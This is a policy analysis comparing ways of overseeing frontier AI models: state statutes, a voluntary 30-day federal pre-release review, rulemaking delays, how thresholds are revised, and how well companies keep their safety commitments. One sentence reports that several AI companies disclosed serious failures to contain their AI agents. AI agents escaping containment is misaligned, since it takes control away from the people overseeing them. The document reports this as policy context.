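Companies decide much of what these laws require of them. Illinois requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks and secures its weights, but does not tell it where to set the thresholds. The developer must then follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. California's law works the same way. If Alder wrote in its framework that it would give CAISI 20 days with every new model, that promise, which now carries no legal penalty, would become legally enforceable. Alder could still remove it, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

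Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold much of the expertise, so California trusts them to devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The disclosures are also meant to help lawmakers write better rules later. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, John Bailey also considers mandated transparency the right starting point because of the pacing problem. This is a reasonable argument about where to start, but it is less reassuring for anyone worried about the next model, since a company can disclose a weak safety plan and still comply with the law.

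Illinois requires the most checking. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it is the first state to require annual independent audits. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the act and its own framework. Like the auditors under the September accord, it does not judge whether a model is safe.

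The penalties are small for companies of this size, which may well worry more about bad publicity. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face the full duties. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the fine, and the act gives members of the public no right to sue.

### Does any of them require review before release?

None of the three laws requires the government to review a model before its release. In Illinois, a developer must publish its report "before, or concurrently with" release, so state officials may first read about a model on the day it is released. Normally every three months, large developers also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries might give officials some warning, but don't give them the power to stop a launch.

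One licence-like provision in Illinois is closer to registering a business than to getting a drug approved. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without having a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state has no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. Operating without a current statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 over a year.

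New York came closer to controlling releases. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would still have judged the risk first, with the state stepping in afterwards. The final act dropped the ban. This fits a wider shift among states from liability toward transparency, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described after the fight over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

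New York has the most room to add to its law without another vote. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the new office can make rules, and Government Technology reports that it will also assess large developers and publish annual reports. The office could probably demand more detail in the disclosures. It would struggle to introduce compulsory review before release, because a state agency also has to stay within its statute. Although *Loper Bright* does not govern how New York's courts read the state's laws, those courts struck down a state health council's indoor smoking rules in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987) because the council had made policy that belonged to the legislature.

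California's lawmakers deliberately left a different gap. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law. A small developer with a very efficient training method could build a dangerous model and not be covered by any of the three statutes.

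Congress could replace this arrangement with a single national law. In June 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed another that autumn. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that any such law must override the states' laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. The three frontier laws are so similar that this objection applies less to them than to AI regulation in general, although their deadlines differ and only one requires an audit. A month later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) saw support for stricter AI regulation among members of the incoming Congress, but noted that their bills would have to survive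 a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

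## How long does each take, to set up and to review a model?

If Congress passed a national AI law in 2027, an agency would probably have to write rules under it before any company handed over a model. Writing those rules could take anywhere from one to ten years. The August framework took the White House about two months, but how long officials then get to review each model matters too.

### Sixty days against four years

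The August framework was ready 63 days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, three days over the order's 60-day limit. That count leaves out the earlier debate inside the administration. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of debate and a change of course after Anthropic's April release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The framework took about four months if counted from that release.

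The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has some of the most detailed figures on how long binding rules take. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), GAO randomly selected 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008, and timed each from the agency's first work on it to the final rule. The average was just over four years, about 25 times the order's 60 days.

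| Agency (four rules each) | Average | Quickest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 1.3 years | Electronic shareholder forums, 0.7 years | Internet proxies, 1.8 years |
| Department of Transportation | 3.3 years | Human space flight, 1.9 years | Air tour safety, 5.1 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 5.5 years | Ethylene oxide emissions, 4.2 years | Two water treatment rules, 6.4 years each |
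| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 7.0 years | Ozone-depleting substances, 0.9 years | Physician labelling, 13.9 years |

Four rules are too few for a reliable agency average, and GAO warns that the sample does not represent all rules. A couple of very slow FDA rules also raise the overall figure; the median of the 16 is about 3.4 years. For most of the rules, the agency took at least as long to prepare the proposal as to turn it into a final rule. The closest parallel to AI in the table may be the rule on human space flight, then a young industry with little safety record. That rule took just under two years.

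Larger samples give shorter times. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a count by Public Citizen, a consumer group, in which economically significant rules, those with effects on the economy of $100 million or more, took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the EPA. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* examined 361 such rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days. Both counts start when the agency first lists a rule in the government's published agenda, so much of the gap probably comes from comparing an average with a median. In the Cato data, 46% of the rules took less than a year and 11% took more than five, and the slowest rules raise an average far more than a median.

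The 401-day median excludes any lawsuit after the rule is final, which could add years for a contested AI rule. It includes 22 rules that agencies issued without proposing them first; without those, the median is 440 days. Each of the two White House reviews in the ordinary procedure typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. A single review can therefore take longer than the order's whole timetable.

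Compulsion can be quick, however. The Commerce Department sent its compulsory survey to AI developers 88 days after President Biden's order, but took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule. Creating a lasting duty for everyone takes years, but when a statute already gives officials the power they need, they can bind a few known companies almost as quickly as they can negotiate with them.

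### Do the procedures cause the delay?

Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) that notice and comment had become so loaded with extra analyses and outside reviews that agencies were starting to look for ways around it that allowed less public participation. This is the ossification thesis, which holds that procedural duties and the threat of lawsuits make agencies slow to issue or revise rules.

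One of McGarity's main examples is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which in its early years issued standards for asbestos, benzene, cotton dust and many other substances. In *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013), he told a Senate subcommittee that this work had stopped completely in 2001. OSHA did not propose its silica dust rule until August 2013, although it expected the rule to save nearly 700 lives a year. The Cato Institute data support McGarity on this agency. They show that OSHA issued four major rules in ten years, and that each took a decade on average.

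But OSHA could be an exception, so Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested the thesis on every federal agency that was actively writing rules. Cary Coglianese, who reviewed the study for the law website Jotwell, puts the sample at 14,495 rules, with data running to 2006. The study compared rules subject to a given procedure, such as White House review or the small-business analysis, with rules that were not, controlling for other factors affecting speed, such as the agency's budget and any deadline from Congress or a court.

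Most rules finished well within two years. Surprisingly, rules subject to these procedures tended to finish sooner than the others. White House review was associated with extra delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken more than about 21 months.

An extra review seems unlikely to save time by itself. Yackee and Yackee suggest that agencies give more attention to rules they know the White House will read. Or the rules sent to the White House may be the ones an agency's leaders already wanted to finish. The study also can't cover rules that agencies never started because they expected a fight, and these are a large part of what worries McGarity.

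In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) looked for a decline over time instead. They took the rules that the Interior Department proposed and issued between 1950 and 1990, and compared those from before 1976 with those from after, when ossification had supposedly set in. The evidence for ossification was "mixed at best". The law professor Richard Pierce replied that the early period was useless as a baseline because, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the turning point in the relationship between courts and agencies had come in 1906.

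McGarity's reply, given in testimony, is more useful for AI. McGarity concedes that the process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones, and limits the claim to "high stakes" rules. These are major rules where the stakes are especially high, the agency is starting or greatly expanding a programme, or the result could set an expensive precedent. A compulsory review of frontier models would meet all three descriptions, and the companies could afford to contest every step. The Yackees' typical rule is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to set up such a review.

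An AI rule wouldn't necessarily take a decade. The Cato Institute found that agencies finished 61 major rules under two new laws, on banking and health insurance, between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012. The president at the time also wanted those rules. An AI rule with both a new law and the president's support might take one or two years, but one with neither might never be finished, like the Commerce Department's.

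### From 90 days to 30

The draft order that Trump declined to sign on 21 May would have given the government 90 days with a new model. The order he signed twelve days later allows up to 30. A&O Shearman consider the shorter period the most significant change in the final text, and describe it as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman defending the result as a "common-sense approach". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that some people in the industry had expected a longer window.

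The best argument for a short window is that the review is voluntary. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the draft, but they admit in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a lab that takes part would release its model later than one that doesn't. They also accept that someone could sincerely think the security gain too small to justify slowing American companies. Three months is a long time in this industry, and the delay would hurt only the companies that cooperated. If enough of them dropped out, a 90-day window would produce less testing than a 30-day one.

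A short review, however, may miss dangers or leave too little time to fix the ones testers find. If testers discover on day 25 of a 30-day review that a model can break into hospital software, the software's maker has five days to write a patch before the trusted partners get the model, and hospitals may need weeks to install it. Anthropic took more than 30 days to widen access to Mythos. A&O Shearman report that the company gave the model to roughly 50 organisations in April and announced the expansion to about 200 only on 2 June.

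Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the 90-day draft was worth its drawbacks. They argued that without an orderly process in place, the White House would have to invent one in a hurry after a serious AI-enabled attack, and would probably overreach.

A review does not have to delay a release by its full length. A developer can give officials access while its own staff run final tests, so a 30-day review might delay the release by only a week, or not at all. But if the developer retrains the model or adds a safeguard in the last few days, testers will have to repeat some of their work or rely on results from a slightly different model.

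### How many models would be in the queue?

A longer review window also means that officials have more models to review at once. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite this example when they ask whether CAISI has the resources for 90-day reviews.

The arithmetic follows a result from the study of queues called Little's law. The average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the time each one stays. Six models in three months is two a month, so:

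- with a 30-day window, 2 models a month × 1 month = 2 models under review on average;
- with a 90-day window, 2 models a month × 3 months = 6 models under review on average.

Models arrive unevenly. If their arrival dates were random, officials with a 30-day window would be reviewing four or more models at once on about one day in seven. With a 90-day window, they would be reviewing nine or more about as often. Rivals that time their launches to upstage each other could make the bunching worse.

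A 90-day review window need not take more staff time than a 30-day one, even though it puts six models under review at once instead of two. Suppose a proper review takes 100 working days of staff time. Two new models a month then need 200 working days each month, or about ten full-time testers, under either window. The longer window makes it easier to spread out the work when several models arrive together. It triples the workload only if testers use the extra time to examine each model three times as thoroughly, which is the main reason for wanting a longer window. It also means guarding access to six unreleased models instead of two.

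There will probably be fewer than two reviews a month under the order, because some models will fall below the cyber threshold and some developers may decline to take part. The number could rise as more models become good at hacking.

CAISI's record suggests that it can handle roughly this many models, at some level of detail. It had done 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if they all took place after the first company agreements in August 2024. But some were of models already released, and a quick comparison of released models takes far less work than a month of trying to make a new one do something dangerous.

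The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing funds and leaves unclear what resources the technical work, including the hacking benchmark, will have. The NSA, which runs the benchmark, has a classified budget, so outsiders can't easily check whether the government has enough testers, even if they know how many work at CAISI.

A month is probably enough to run automated hacking tests and have specialists investigate the most worrying results. It is short for an experiment that must recruit people and measure how much more damage they could do with the model's help. It is also short for a second round of tests after the developer has fixed the problems found in the first round.

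The median major rulemaking takes 401 days. At two releases a month, companies would bring out about 26 models in that time. A rule that described the dangers of particular models would be out of date before it took effect, so an agency would do better to write rules about how reviews work and let its staff choose the tests.

### Do deadlines make reviews worse?

The FDA has worked under negotiated review deadlines for more than thirty years. For two decades before 1992, it had no time limit for reviewing new drugs, and patients' groups and manufacturers complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency commits to review times negotiated with the industry. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years. By 2008, the FDA was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications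 within ten months, or six months for priority drugs.

The average FDA drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The ten-month deadline is for a decision, which can be a request for more evidence, so an approval can take much longer. Researchers dispute whether the deadlines made the decisions worse.

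In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues Zucker and Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine that compared drugs approved just before a deadline with other drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the FDA later gave it a "black box" warning, the strongest label warning, or if it left the market. In the original figures, 14% of the drugs approved just before the deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

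The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. The study put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, which suggests that the two sides were counting differently.

Carpenter published a correction that July, admitting mistakes but saying that the FDA's own records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of the 88 just-before-deadline drugs and 5% of the other 226. The risk was now three times as high, down from nearly five. These percentages come to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter conceded that the original study had left out "four or five" black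 box warnings, and with totals this small, a few errors can change the result a lot.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covered a longer period and more kinds of safety problem, including safety alerts and major changes to a drug's label. It again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that deadlines may cut short the discussions at the end of a review, when officials settle the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks.

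One objection is that easy cases finish early, so a drug that takes reviewers right up to the deadline may be riskier to begin with and would then cause more problems however long they had. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 study left out obvious factors of this kind and contained several clear data errors. With cleaner data and more controls, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, the agency whose work was under criticism, but that is no reason to dismiss the statistics.

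*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 act and found no significant difference in how often they received black box warnings. This counts against the idea that faster review made drugs less safe in general. It doesn't rule out harm from last-minute decisions, because the extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadline made a few worse. Overall, the evidence that deadlines harm drug reviews is suggestive but weak.

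For AI, fees may matter as much as deadlines. In 2008 the FDA was spending about $680 million a year on reviewing new drugs, and drug companies paid roughly half of that in fees, according to KFF Health News. Reviews got faster partly because those fees paid for more reviewers. Executive Order 14409 has no such fee.

FDA reviewers have ten months to review years of clinical trial data, and they can withhold approval if they still have doubts at the end. AI testers have at most 30 days, after which the developer can release the model even if the testers haven't finished.

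## How is each revised when AI changes?

Thirty days of testing achieve little if the tests are designed for last year's dangers. Thresholds for frontier models could also become outdated, as the threshold for supercomputers did. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

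### Changing an agreement

The parties to an agreement can change it whenever they both want to. CAISI and a developer could add a new kind of test to their memorandum without publishing a draft or waiting for comments. But CAISI can't add requirements unless the developer consents, and a developer that wants to do less can usually leave the agreement.

Executive Order 14409 lets officials make some changes on their own. The order, as published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the classified cyber tests. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) interprets this to mean that the tests should presumably keep up with the frontier. The NSA director can also move the threshold without any company's consent. The president would have to amend the order to add tests for, say, biological capabilities, but could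 do so in a day.

Outsiders may not notice any of these changes. Cooley contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the August framework. But a smaller developer might learn of new terms only when it asked to take part.

### Changing an American rule

An agency that wants to amend a rule usually has to repeat notice and comment and explain the change. *F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about swearing on television, is the leading case on how good that explanation must be.

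A US agency that changes a policy must acknowledge the change and show that the new policy is lawful and has good reasons behind it, but it does not have to convince judges that the new policy is better than the old one. The Supreme Court applied this standard to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which for years had treated a single swear word in a live broadcast as too fleeting to punish. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at the Golden Globes, the FCC announced that one word could be enough to punish, and it later found two awards shows on Fox indecent. An appeals court set this aside because the FCC had not explained why its old reasons no longer held, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four.

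An agency must explain a policy change more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old one. Both are likely with AI. For example, an agency might find a test adequate in 2027, and developers might spend millions of dollars building their safety work around it. If the agency decided in 2028 that the test was no longer adequate, it might have to explain why. New evidence about what models can do should usually be enough.

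The Court also did not require evidence that nobody could obtain. The FCC had no data on how much a stray swear word harms children, and the Court accepted that no one could run a controlled experiment to measure it. An agency worried about a catastrophe that has not happened could make a similar argument, but the argument would be weaker if the agency could have tested the models and had not.

An agency must also give reasons for repealing a rule. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's attempt to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not properly justified the change. The procedure therefore slows down efforts to weaken rules as well as efforts to strengthen them.

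*Loper Bright* makes some updates riskier. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one with up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower was not small. The department won in 2011 under *Chevron*, but according to LawAI's paper, the department's argument would probably fare worse today. Likewise, if Congress had allowed an agency to update only a computing threshold, the agency might be unable to switch to another measure. Congress could grant much broader powers, but opponents could then argue that it had handed too large a decision to officials.

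### Shortcuts and their risks

The good-cause exception lets an agency skip notice and comment when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. In October 2023 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China and waived the usual 30-day wait.

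Export controls are exempt from most of the ordinary rulemaking procedure, but an agency regulating domestic AI models could not count on the same freedom. To skip that procedure, it would have to persuade a judge that it faced a real emergency, which gets harder the longer it has known about the danger. If it failed, the judge could strike down the rule and the agency would have to start again. Congress could reduce this risk by writing a shorter procedure into an AI statute, and the White House can waive its own review.

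An agency can publish guidance even faster. If a rule already required "appropriate" tests for biological risk, the agency could describe a new test in guidance within weeks. But guidance cannot create a new duty, and courts can set it aside if the agency treats it as binding. The next administration can withdraw it just as quickly.

### Writing law that can adjust

Lawmakers who act early may entrench a bad policy, but if they wait they may leave people unprotected, a problem Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma. They can ease it by putting a number in the statute and letting someone other than the legislature change it.

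Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

The Commission must amend this threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, using a delegated act, which is a rule it adopts under a power from the EU's legislature. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the steps. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the act within three months, or extend that period by three more. The act can take effect sooner if both say they won't object.

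This is much quicker than passing a new statute, but the official text of 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms (2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*), and the Commission still had not committed to changing it.

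An outdated threshold mostly makes the law cover too many models. Missing dangerous models is less of a problem, because the Commission can designate them even if they fall below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

California's legislature kept the final decision on updating SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The public could send suggestions until the end of May 2026. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Both considerations favor a computing threshold, because a developer can estimate computing power before training but can measure most capabilities only afterwards.

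The department can only make recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Center for Data Innovation argues that the definition of a frontier model should evolve with the technology and contrasts California's annual reassessment with the Commission's power to amend thresholds.

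LawAI lists three reasons to hesitate before giving officials that power: companies may struggle to plan, officials may stretch the law further than legislators intended, and a state agency may lack the expertise. It recommends predictable reviews, set procedures, and enough money and expert help for whoever makes the updates. These measures would help with planning and expertise but would do less to reassure someone who distrusts the officials.

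Legislators can also add a sunset clause, which ends a law or a power on a set date unless they renew it. This forces them to review it, but a deadlocked legislature can let a good law expire unintentionally. Under the AI Act, the Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so deadlock alone would not end it. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

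A more experimental idea is to tie a law's starting date to progress in AI. LawAI (2026) proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a regulation takes effect only once an AI system can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. In its example, the system would have to check a model for $10,000 or less, with error rates of 1% or less. The trigger might appeal to people who accept that regulation will be needed but fear it will come too early. LawAI admits that officials hostile to the law could delay it by refusing to declare that such a system exists.

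### Which way do agreements move?

Agreements are easier to change than formal rules, but the changes may not improve oversight. Cutting the review window from 90 days to 30 favored the companies, and some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

President Biden's 2023 order required the Commerce Department to update its technical thresholds "as needed on a regular basis". Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. It was just as easy to abandon as an agreement, since one person could end it.

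Companies have also rewritten their safety frameworks, which describe how they test for dangers and will respond to them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September.

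Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In 2023 it had promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. It stopped committing to do this alone, arguing that a pause would do little good if competitors carried on. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports, which made the new version stricter in some ways, but it gave up the commitment that would have been the greatest burden on the company. No government had to approve any of these changes. SB 53's requirement to publish and justify such changes makes a weaker framework easier to spot but doesn't prevent one.

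The September accord, however, became stricter when the companies accepted deadlines in December. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed serious failures to contain their AI agents. Agreements seem able to tighten quickly when both companies and officials are worried, but they can loosen just as quickly when either side stops worrying or a competitor pulls ahead.

### Binding rules give way too

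The Commerce Department's export rule of January 2025 covered advanced AI chips and model weights. It was an interim final rule, and companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

This case is weak evidence about how easily a government could drop an ordinary rule, because export controls are exempt from notice and comment. The instruction not to enforce the rule is more worrying, since leaders of other agencies could do the same. Formally repealing a rule takes time and requires an agency to give reasons, but courts rarely force an agency to enforce a rule against a particular company.

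The EU loosened its rules by passing another law. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, after consultations that it said had revealed problems that could jeopardise key parts of the AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) followed on 8 July 2026. It moved the duties for standalone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028.

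The new law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, so companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that slower rivals could put off spending. Mills cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems.

The Omnibus weakened the Act in some ways, but it also added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The postponement did not cover the duties for frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models before release and restrict access to them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

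Legislators can weaken a law before they pass it, too. Before passing SB 53, California legislators dropped compulsory audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. These changes are described in the committee's public analysis, but there is no comparable public record of how 90 days became 30.

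### Adding one test

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 scientists show that new AI models can coach an amateur through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. Existing tests missed this because they relied on written questions. The scientists already have a better test, so only the legal steps remain. For the two agency rules in the table, suppose also that Congress has given an agency the power to require such tests, though in reality it has not.

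| Instrument | Who must agree | Earliest start | Who has to take the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreement | CAISI and the developer | February 2027 | Nobody; developers can refuse |
| September accord | Each company, for its own controls | February 2027 | Nobody; each company decides |
| Executive Order 14409 | The president, then each developer | February 2027, or 2 April if agencies get 60 days again | Nobody; developers can refuse |
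| EU AI Act, existing powers | The Commission | Probably within weeks | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| US interim final rule | The agency and the White House | Perhaps March 2027 | Every developer in scope, unless a judge blocks the rule |
| Ordinary US rule | The agency and the White House, after public comment | 29 September 2027 | Every developer in scope |
| California law | The legislature and the governor | 1 January 2028, or on signing with a two-thirds vote | Every developer in scope |

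The September date for an ordinary rule is optimistic because it leaves the agency's staff no time to draft the proposal or answer comments. Its 240 days cover only two White House reviews of 75 days each, 30 days for comments and the 60 days before a major rule takes effect. At the median pace of 401 days, plus the 60-day wait, the rule would take effect on 7 May 2028. If companies kept releasing about two frontier models a month, they would release 16 before the September date.

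The EU can move faster because its law already requires providers to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission would be applying an existing duty to a new danger. If the danger also appeared in many smaller models, the Commission might want to lower the computing threshold. After consulting experts for a month, it could adopt a delegated act on 1 March. The act would take effect around 1 June, or 1 September if the Parliament or the Council asked for more time.

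If Alder, the imagined developer, decided in 2029 that the test cost too much, it could leave its agreement with CAISI and drop the test that day. Under a federal rule, it would have to keep testing until the agency had proposed a repeal, taken comments and given reasons that would hold up in court, unless new leaders stopped enforcing the rule. In California, it would need to persuade the legislature to change the law.

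## Do companies keep commitments that no law enforces?

Alder could drop the test in a day because it had only promised to run it. Real AI companies have made many such promises to governments since 2023, and researchers have checked several sets of them. The companies kept a fair share, most reliably when the promise took little effort or suited them anyway. For many of the other promises, outsiders can't tell whether the companies kept them.

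### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and label AI-generated content. They said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

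Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the others with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

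A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove a breach. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to keep details of their defences secret, since those details could help thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points for weight security, so other developers could probably have disclosed more without weakening their security.

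A company could also earn a point without behaving well overall, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other behaviour worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. The average was 84% among the eight companies that do make them.

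Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, based on their 2024 memoranda with CAISI's predecessor. The researchers found no evidence that the other 14 companies had done anything as specific to keep this promise.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises that are easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. The thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

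Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Twelve of the 20 have published a framework. This is a clearer measure than a White House score because publishing a framework is what the companies promised to do. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and still found only twelve developers with one, about a year and a half after the deadline. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so the leading American developers have published at a higher rate than the overall 60%.

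A published framework may commit a company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossibly high standards don't fully explain the low scores.

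The results most relevant to the Seoul promise concern risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining it, and many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that promises to stop at a severe risk but decides for itself what counts as severe will rarely have to admit that it broke the promise.

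These scores measure what companies wrote down. A company may test its models more carefully than its framework describes, or it may ignore a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues also measured the frameworks against good risk management in general, which involves more than the Seoul text required. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises.

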